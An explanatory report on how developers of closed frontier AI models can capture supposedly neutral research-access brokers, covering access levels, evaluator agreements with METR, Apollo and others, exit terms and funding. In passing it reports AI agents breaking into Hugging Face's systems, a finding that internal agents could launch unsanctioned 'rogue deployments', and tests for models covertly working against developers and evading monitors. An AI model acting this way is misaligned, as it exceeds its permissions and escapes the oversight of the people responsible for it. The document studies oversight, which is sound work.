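# Capture of AI Model Access Brokers by Frontier Developers: How to Detect and Prevent It

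## What an access broker does and what capture means

An access broker is an organisation that arranges outside researchers' access to AI models and decides some of the terms. Developers build and control frontier models, the most capable models of their time. University groups, non-profit organisations and independent specialists who want to study these models have no general right to do so. A broker takes their applications, agrees with the developers what each applicant may see, and answers to both applicants and developers for the result.

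The arrangement works only while both sides can rely on the broker's neutrality. Capture is a lasting shift in a supposedly neutral body's decisions towards the interests of those it deals with or oversees. A captured broker can still approve projects and issue annual reports, but capture changes which projects it approves, how much it lets researchers see, and which findings are published.

### Why outside researchers need permission

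Most leading developers keep their strongest models closed. A closed model runs on the developer's own servers, and outsiders reach it through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send queries and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, and study them without asking permission. But findings about open models may not apply to closed ones.

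Users of a closed model must accept the developer's terms of service, which usually forbid much of what safety research involves, such as bypassing the model's safeguards or eliciting hateful text. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly and without warning or justification suspended the account of an artist whose tests had found a "visual plagiarism problem". Developers could also sue researchers, for instance under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer. The paper draws on informal discussions among people who do this research, and Longpre and colleagues concede that it therefore misses everyone the legal risk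 had already deterred. Some of the rules have also changed. OpenAI widened its legal protection for researchers after reading an early draft.

Several developers run programmes that give selected researchers official access. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the rules of seven companies, describes researchers choosing between waiting for a programme that may never reply and breaking company policy at the risk of losing their accounts. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, studied six developers and concluded that each controlled access for research on its own products and could favour work that matched its priorities or threatened it less commercially. They proposed that an independent body, in effect an access broker, make the selection instead.

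### Levels of access

Two researchers who both "have access" to a model may be able to do very different things with it. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into what the developer shares (outputs, weights, code, training data), how recipients can use it (sampling outputs, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying) and who receives it. A developer can vary each of these separately, so an access agreement needs more detail than "open" or "closed".

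Access to a model is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. The first three rows below follow *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which matters little for the definitions but more for the paper's ratings of how dangerous each kind of access is.

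| Level | What the researcher can see or do | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the answers, with basic documentation | Finding harmful outputs and simple vulnerabilities |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next pieces of text, change how it samples them, or fine-tune it (train it further on a chosen dataset) | Drawing out abilities that ordinary prompts miss |
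| White-box | Also see the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while it handles a prompt | Investigating why the model behaves as it does |
| Outside-the-box | See training data, source code, design documents and internal test results | Checking how the developer built and tested the model |

Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access. Separating them is more useful here, because a developer can grant one kind of access and refuse another. Access to training data let auditors find racist material and child sexual abuse imagery in LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train some image models. Outsiders could not run the same audit on the leading closed models because, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, the developers withheld training data for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

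More queries do not remove all the limits of black-box testing. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. A tester who knows nothing about the model's design may also attribute a pattern in the answers to the wrong cause. Deeper access solves some of these problems, but it makes a leak more harmful, and not every project needs it. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed earlier research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that access frequently limits research and that the access required varies greatly between research areas. A broker that offered everyone the same package would give some applicants far too little access and others more than they could justify.

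The terms a broker has to negotiate also depend on where the model runs and what the access is for. Under hosted access, the model runs on the developer's servers and the researcher's queries pass through them, whatever the level of access. *Model access for third parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes access to study a model from access to use it, for example to speed up a safety organisation's own research. Ordinary customers can buy access to use a model unless the developer has not released it.

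### The five decisions

A broker can decide who gets access, which questions they may pursue, what terms they work under, who sees their queries, and what they may publish. Few proposals give one body all five powers, and a body with only one or two may look much more powerful than it is.

Admission is the most visible part of a broker's work. Developers' programmes have typically asked applicants for a profile and a research plan. These are reasonable requests, but they also give the company grounds to turn down people it would rather not help. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved an applicant's chances. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside testers it chose for GPT-4 before release leaned towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain, and it later recruited more widely. A broker would replace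 personal acquaintance with eligibility criteria, the written rules on which people and research questions may receive access.

Those rules can affect which questions researchers study as well as who gets access. In 2024, both OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere published the research areas that most interested them, and Harrington and Vermeulen thought such lists might influence what researchers chose to work on. The effect would be hard to trace, because a researcher who drops an unwelcome topic before applying leaves no rejected application.

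The terms of a grant cover the level of access, its length, the number of queries, the price, and whether the developer's ordinary usage policy still applies. The usage policy can determine whether a grant is worth having. Harrington and Vermeulen recorded that Anthropic's 2024 programme gave researchers $1,000 in credits for free model use, but did not exempt them from the usage policy or let them fine-tune models. A researcher whose project was to provoke forbidden outputs could be accepted and still break the rules by doing the work.

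A developer that reads a research team's queries can see the study's design and what the team suspects before there are any results, and could in principle patch the behaviour before the team publishes. Developers also have a reason to read the queries, because they reveal misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, uses the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both the developer's designs and the independent tester's results. It describes the problem as broadly unexplored, despite proposals for secure technical environments and encrypted tests. Longpre and colleagues propose a partial solution in which the developer would issue keys to universities or non-profit organisations, and each would authorise its own researchers and answer for misuse under its keys.

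Publication comes last and can undo the other four. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessors' work when the assessors receive non-public information. One common way to do this is through a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from a report before it is published. A broker could hold that right itself, or let the developer use it only on listed grounds.

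A broker's authority over each decision may be binding or advisory. In 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a review board that would read research proposals and recommend which ones a developer should accept. The developer would still approve, reject or defer each one, so even a fully independent board could leave the developer free to choose. Article 40(4) of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers data held by very large online platforms, gives companies much less discretion. Harrington and Vermeulen explain that a platform can object only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

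### Who does this work today

As of November 2026, no dedicated neutral broker for closed frontier models appears to exist. Several kinds of organisation do part of the job.

In developers' own access programmes, the developer handles admission, terms and credits without an intermediary. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had programmes for researchers who wanted API access, while Google, Inflection and Midjourney had none. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process an application and did not reply to applicants it rejected. These details are now out of date, but they show how selection works when a company chooses who may study it.

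An evaluator is an organisation that tests models or developers' safety practices. Two of the best known are METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Evaluators negotiate access for their own staff and do not normally pass it on to other researchers, but their contracts are the best evidence of what developers will concede. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Some are for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Each agreement has its own scope, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor.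 A broker with standard terms would prevent OpenAI from doing this.

State AI institutes have more standing, though less power than their names suggest. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its early access to models rests on voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models under voluntary agreements, and since 2025 its mandate has centred on national security. Even the European Union has this problem despite its binding AI law. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described its regulators as dependent on companies volunteering access. The code of practice under that law commits its signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient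 access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that the code does not clarify what appropriate access means. All these institutes test models themselves, and none exists mainly to give other researchers access.

Research infrastructure comes closest to brokering in the literal sense. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a National Science Foundation pilot, allocates computing resources to researchers who apply, and developers contribute model credits to it. Longpre and colleagues wanted it to help choose a wider network of trusted intermediaries. They also cited a working precedent from another field, the University of Michigan's role as intermediary for independent research on Meta's social media user data. Credits pay for queries, but they do not by themselves give researchers access to a model's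 internals or protect findings from redaction.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a safety standards organisation, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its standards could influence what access developers think they owe, but it would not be an access broker, because writing standards does not give anyone access to a model.

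Otherwise, developers negotiate access directly with each outside party. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Evidence about the capture of brokers therefore has to come largely from evaluators, developers' programmes and comparable bodies in other fields, and none of it applies perfectly to brokers. For instance, an evaluator that offends a developer can lose its own access, but a broker that does so may lose access for hundreds of researchers who had no part in the dispute.

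### What capture means

The term "capture" comes from the study of government regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a regulated industry has a large, concentrated stake in the rules and can organise to give politicians the votes and resources they need in exchange for favourable regulation, while each member of the public loses too little to make resistance worthwhile. He tested this partly by comparing state limits on truck weights with the strength of the interests for and against road haulage.

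As in regulatory capture, developers have a concentrated stake in what outsiders find, while the readers who would benefit from an awkward finding are scattered. But a regulator can usually compel cooperation, whereas a broker without a statute behind it needs the developers' consent to have any access to offer. The broker is therefore under pressure to please developers from the first day, even before any of them tries to influence it.

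Pressure alone does not prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss complained that scholars diagnosed capture too readily, often because they disliked a policy that an industry liked. They asked for three things: an account of the public interest that critics can contest, evidence that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

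Suppose a broker begins to reject most proposals on how chatbots affect lonely users. Its charter, which promises access based on scientific merit, can serve as the public-interest standard. Reviewers who do not know the outcomes could rescore old proposals to see whether the rejected ones were weaker than the accepted ones. To show that industry influenced the rejections, an investigator would need letters, meeting notes or a funding threat that came before the change. Without such evidence, the change could have another cause, such as the loss of the one reviewer who understood the subject or too few staff for the backlog.

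Requiring proof of intent protects people from careless accusations, but it sets a high bar for anyone designing a broker, because records of intent are rare and waiting for them means acting late. A broker that developers set up to be agreeable from the start would also show no shift over time, so its decisions would need to be compared with what it claims to be. For design purposes, it makes sense to treat a sustained tilt in decisions as enough reason to repair the broker, and to require the full three-part proof only for the charge that a particular developer caused the tilt.

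Cognitive capture works through shared assumptions, status and relationships, without payment or threats. Staff may come to regard a developer's view of risk as the competent view and base their decisions on it without anyone asking them to.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would do better with no such regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit but leaves some. Without a broker, researchers are in the situation Longpre and colleagues described, waiting on company programmes or risking the loss of their accounts. A broker that mildly favours developers could still improve on that. But a broker's approval lends credibility to the developer, and a poor broker can remove the political pressure for a better one, so it may do more harm than its own decisions show.

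Ordinary cooperation is not capture. A broker's staff will talk to developers every week, ask their engineers why an API returns errors and sometimes accept their advice on which experiments will not run. They should also let developers correct factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies structured opportunities to do this while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. Cooperation differs from capture in who makes the final decision and whether the exchange is recorded. Telling the broker that it tested the March version of a model is a factual correction, while asking for a gentler summary is an attempt to influence the conclusions.

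Justified security limits are harder to distinguish from capture, since a developer can cite security for almost any refusal. But the risks are real. Hurel and colleagues list several, including model theft, reconstruction of the model's abilities, manipulation, accidental exposure and stolen credentials, and developers who ignored them would endanger other people as well as their own profits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes leaks by outside evaluators as possible but unlikely, and suggests safeguards from other industries, such as splitting duties between people.

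A genuine security limit should match the kind of access it restricts and apply equally to friendly and critical applicants. Fear of theft can justify refusing a copy of the weights or requiring researchers to work on the developer's premises, but not refusing ordinary queries to a team studying political bias. The one exception is research on a dangerous subject, where restricting access by topic can be legitimate because a project that asks a model for help with a pathogen, for example, may produce hazardous text at any level of access. In such cases, a broker can still insist that someone other than the developer check the reason against a short written list of permitted grounds, like the one in the Digital Services Act.

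### The example broker

The following broker is invented. No real organisation has these figures, which stay fixed wherever the example returns.

| Feature of the example broker | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly resources | $12m |
| From foundations | $4m |
| Cash from developers | $2m |
| Model credits from developers | $6m, of which $4m from one developer |
| Board | 9 seats, 4 of them nominated by developers |
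| Staff | 30, of whom 9 came from developers |
| Applications | 200 a year |

The broker presents itself as neutral, takes applications from outside researchers and arranges access to the closed models of more than one developer. The table does not prove capture. Developers nominate a minority of the board, and most of the staff have never worked for a developer. A broker with no former developer employees might struggle to understand the systems it deals with, and one without credits would have to find another $6m a year or turn researchers away. But developers supply two-thirds of the broker's resources, and a single company supplies a third of the total in a form that only it can provide.

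## Check who can withdraw access

An access broker offers researchers access to models that developers own. If a developer ends its agreement, the broker's applicants lose access to that company's models and usually can't get the same access elsewhere. The developer loses some goodwill and perhaps some findings it could have used, but it keeps its model, its customers and its own safety staff.

In negotiation theory, the party with the better outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if the deal fails, can usually hold out for better terms. A developer that leaves a broker can hire an evaluator of its choice, run its own researcher programme or do nothing. The broker still has its other developers and open-weight models, but neither replaces the model it has lost.

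A developer can influence a broker without threatening anyone, because the broker's director knows which company supplies what and can work out the likely consequences of an unwelcome decision. A lack of threats in the correspondence is therefore weak evidence that the broker is independent. Anyone judging its independence should first check the exit terms for who can end access, how quickly, for what reasons, and whether the public would find out.

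### What the example broker would lose

Suppose the example broker loses the developer that contributed $4m of its $6m in model credits and none of its $2m in cash.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly resources | $12m | $8m |
| Model credits | $6m | $2m |
| Cash from foundations and developers | $6m | $6m |
| Share of resources from developers | Two-thirds | Half |

The broker has lost a third of its resources and two-thirds of its credits. If researchers applied for models in proportion to the credits, about 133 of the 200 applications a year would be for models the broker could no longer supply. Yet developers now provide a smaller share of its resources, so the broker could present the departure in its annual report as a gain in independence. If the same developer had also given the $2m in cash, the broker would have lost half its resources.

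Buying the missing queries at list price would cost the broker $4m of its $6m in cash. That would leave $2m for 30 staff, about $67,000 each before rent or any other expense. The broker also could not buy white-box access or a model that the developer has not released.

If a broker values a project on a sensitive subject at $100,000, its director may still reject it for fear that approval would slightly raise the chance of the developer leaving. The expected loss is that increase multiplied by $4m, which comes to $100,000 if the increase is 2.5 percentage points. On these rough numbers, a director who feared a larger increase would do better to reject the project. The director need not be acting in bad faith, because the $4m supports other researchers' work and a conscientious director might turn down one project to protect a hundred. The estimate may also be quite wrong, and if the director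 always rejects such projects, nobody will ever learn whether the developer would have left. To help, a remedy has to shrink the $4m or make the developer less likely to leave over one decision.

The loss also depends on the kind of research. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, their number of queries and how deeply they could access a model. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. When it had to detect a developer substituting the model's answer to a different input, access to the model's internals was decisive. For detecting lies by four open-weight language models, access to the first layer of internal activations was crucial, while more data and computing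 power helped modestly.

The fairness and substitution tests used small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues had trained, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. Still, if a developer left, a broker whose researchers mostly measure bias could buy ordinary queries and cope far better than one whose researchers look inside models.

### What METR conceded in order to get in

METR is an evaluator rather than a broker, but it has been more open than most about how this dependence affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

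Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

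According to METR's summary, any of the four participants could "exit silently", for any reason, at any point before they approved non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had joined and then dropped out, the list of participants would have looked the same.

Other terms favoured METR. No company had the right to approve the industry-level report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR gave the companies notice by sending them a draft a week before publication, and made minor edits in response. The companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

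METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot. It gives the silent exit and its relatively high bar for contesting redactions as examples. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

This falls well short of the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Careful authors leave out claims they cannot defend, and METR stands by its conclusions. The main one was hardly flattering, since METR found that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. But readers cannot check the choices METR describes, and METR explains them by the need for good relations and mentions no threat.

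More money would not have changed this, because an evaluator that can pay its staff without a developer's help still needs the developer's permission to look at an unreleased model. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71m in commitments in six months. It states on its page *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this work, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (the units of text in which developers measure model use).

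The relationship is also continuous. METR lists six pieces of work on Anthropic's models or safety practices between March and early November 2026, so there has nearly always been a next engagement to protect. Repeated dealings put some pressure on the developer too, since a company that suddenly stopped working with an evaluator it had let in six times would look odd, but this pressure only works if someone notices.

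### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, developers made it harder for themselves to shut evaluators out by pledging them access. The pledges followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

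The inquiry into the incident shows how much access outsiders could expect before the pledges. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The six days also depended on OpenAI, since Mother Jones reports that the researchers initially had two days on site and that OpenAI later invited them back twice.

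Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published at the end of September, explained why evaluators wanted more than this. Outside testers had mostly examined the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo proposed "employee-equivalent access", but employees at these companies do not all see the same things, so much would still have to be negotiated.

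### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its arrangements on 15 October. According to Reuters, it was developing three tiers of access, with better publication rights at the deeper tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, subject to redactions the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
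| 3 | Employee-like access | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's internal design. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about limits on access.

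SecureBio's far narrower task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and talking to Hugging Face.

Outside experts quoted by Reuters worried about independence because the companies choose their own reviewers. The tiers also threaten independence, though less obviously. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has a reason to finish that review on good terms. The arrangement could be innocent, since a company may reasonably want to see how an organisation handles secrets before showing it more. Anthropic could make it easier to tell such caution from a reward for a favourable review by publishing its criteria for moving up a tier and limiting them to security and competence.

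### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the analysis of a model's internal workings. The evaluators have widely different permissions. Some of the work concerns reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which the model learns from rewards for its answers, and some uses checkpoints, versions of a model saved part-way through training.

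| Evaluator | Task | What it may see | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, reinforcement learning results with reasoning and rewards, monitoring records | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
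| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | One selected run, with less scope than METR's own October proposal |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
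| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The details come from the evaluators themselves and from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro, Mother Jones and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Those about Apollo also come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Within its one run, METR sets its own priorities and can refine its searches and experiments as it goes. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring of its models. Goodfire's arrangement is the hardest to call an independent assessment. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thought it looked a lot like contract work.

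OpenAI chose all four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must also approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for problems of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are proper grounds, but a company that disliked a researcher's earlier work could probably find a confidentiality concern to justify rejecting that person. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of OpenAI's structure.

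OpenAI controls conversations with its staff more tightly than documents. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI selects, although Apollo may suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the Apollo team, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mother Jones reports that Transluce, too, can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved beforehand. Under these rules, an employee with doubts about a training run could not raise them with an evaluator without OpenAI's knowledge.

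OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. A broker would benefit from including that promise in its own contracts.

### Whether OpenAI's terms match its pledge

The charge that they do not is hard to dismiss because two of the four evaluators support it. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level access. According to EconoTimes, Apollo said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

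Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had since fired, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but thought they fell short of Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls, but did not mention Altman's pledge.

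Some of these critics have a stake. Korbak had lost his job, Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Von Arx leads a group that campaigns for better oversight. The published terms still support their narrow point, since employees are not normally limited to a list of colleagues they may talk to.

OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and there is a procedure for getting OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for testing its safety claims.

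In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI read the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. The evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and had contact with staff, and Apollo could ask for more.

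Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet say where the limit lies. But the dispute shows that after the assessment had been agreed, Apollo was still negotiating its access with the company it was assessing. Apollo had some leverage because it could explain its limits publicly, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the deal. A broker with the same right might be slower to use it because other applicants' access would be at stake.

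### Terms that make leaving harder

A notice period is the simplest protection. If the $4m developer had to give the example broker twelve months' notice, researchers could finish nine-month projects already under way, and the broker would have a year to find other support. The clause has to cover partial withdrawal as well, because a developer can keep its name on the broker's website while it cuts query limits, delays approvals or leaves out its newest model. Contract length also matters, because a developer on a one-year contract can leave when it ends, whatever the notice period. Longer contracts with staggered end dates would mean the broker didn't have to renegotiate with everyone at once.

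The notice period needs an exception for security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed that they had reached no sensitive information. A developer must be able to disable a stolen key immediately, without waiting twelve months. The contract can let a developer suspend the affected accounts immediately for a fixed period, say 30 days, and then require it to restore access or give ordinary notice. Without that limit, a developer could avoid the notice requirement by suspending access indefinitely.

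Disclosure discourages developers from leaving. The broker could keep a public register of when each developer joined, reduced the access it gave or left, along with its stated reason. Transluce has accepted a version of this for its pilot and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. However, some developers may refuse to join a scheme they cannot leave quietly, which helps to explain why METR offered a silent exit in a first attempt with no established template. A broker could allow a quiet exit during negotiations but require disclosure once the contract is signed, when silence would protect only the developer.

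A broker that has contracts with several developers loses less if any one of them leaves. If four companies each gave the example broker $1.5m in credits, one departure would remove 12.5 per cent of its resources, compared with a third for the $4m developer's departure. In the earlier calculation, the director would then tolerate an increase of almost 7 percentage points in the risk of departure before giving up a $100,000 project, up from 2.5.

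The protection is incomplete because research on one developer's model can't be done on another's, and developers who share an objection might leave together. It can also create new sensitivities, as METR's reluctance to invite comparisons between companies suggests. Common terms would help by stopping a developer from offering the broker better access in return for softer conditions than its rivals accepted.

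These terms bind only developers that have signed, and none of them makes a developer join or stay after its contract ends.

### What the law obliges developers to open

Only a legal duty to admit outsiders would change the broker's bargaining position. If a developer had to grant access to qualified applicants anyway, it would gain little by leaving the broker. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act's rule on platform data, which permits only a few objections, but it gives researchers no comparable right to access the internals of a frontier model.

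The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promises evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the wording is loose. Under the Code, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes an access level for each. Best practice would mean black-box queries with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. The state of the art would mean grey-box access with substantial information, and the more innovative standard would mean white-box access with comprehensive information. These levels are the paper's own interpretation and may change as practice does. Under that interpretation, a developer could give one evaluator only black-box queries and another full white-box access, and describe both as appropriate.

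The wording on time matters as much. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the same paper. The commitment is also made to evaluators, so researchers who apply through a broker would benefit only if they counted as evaluators under the Code. A broker operating in Europe should settle whether they do before promising them anything.

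A California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger this duty. Even when the duty applies, a report to the authorities does not let a researcher examine the model.

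Goyal and colleagues also note that some US federal proposals would require audits of frontier companies. Such a requirement might not help a broker much, because a developer could comply by hiring one firm and still refuse everyone else. As introduced in 2025, two Californian bills on AI oversight would not have entitled outside researchers to use a developer's model. SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state.

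Legislatures can rewrite a bill completely between introduction and final vote, so a broker's lawyers should check the official record for the current wording and status of both, as well as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in Congress and SB 315 in Illinois. They should look for the clause that decides who picks the outsider. If the developer picks, the evaluator or broker still depends on the developer's goodwill, and the law only ensures that someone is appointed.

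## Check who pays, in money and in model credits

A broker can raise money from many sources, but only a developer can grant access to its closed models. The broker's funding is therefore easier to change than its access. Funding is also easier to examine, because grants and contracts leave records.

Payment can influence a broker's decisions without anything resembling a bribe, because a broker that hopes to renew a grant has a reason not to annoy the giver. The example broker has $6m in cash for 30 staff and all its other costs, or $200,000 per post, so the developers' $2m pays for ten posts. If that money comes up for renewal in March, the director may wait until April to start a project that could embarrass one of the developers. The delay looks like ordinary scheduling, and the developer may never hear of it.

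A developer can also gain influence with money it has not yet given. If it mentions that it might add $1m a year, the broker's director can start planning for five more staff. The possible funding won't appear in the accounts, so anyone judging the broker's independence should also read its budget forecasts and hiring plans.

Credits make a broker more dependent on the provider than cash does. If one foundation stops its grant, another can replace it, but only the developer can issue credits for its closed model. If the developer stops, a foundation can at most give the broker money to buy queries at the developer's price, assuming the developer will sell them. The developer can also decide when credits expire and which models they cover.

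### Pricing the credits

The example broker can truthfully report two very different figures for its dependence on developers.

| | From developers | From foundations | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $2m | $4m | 33% |
| Cash and credits at list price | $8m | $4m | 67% |

A broker that leaves model credits out of its annual report appears to have mostly charitable funding. Including the credits means putting a price on them, and the developer and the broker may reasonably disagree about that price. Developers spend less on running a model than they charge customers for it. If the cost were a quarter of the list price, the $6m in credits would cost developers $1.5m, and they would be providing 47% of the broker's resources.

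That lower figure measures what the developers give up. A better measure of the broker's dependence is what it would have to pay for the same queries, which is the list price minus any discount an ordinary large customer could get. With a 25% discount, the developers' share would be 62%. That share falls below half only if the credits are worth less than a third of list price, so the exact discount hardly affects the conclusion.

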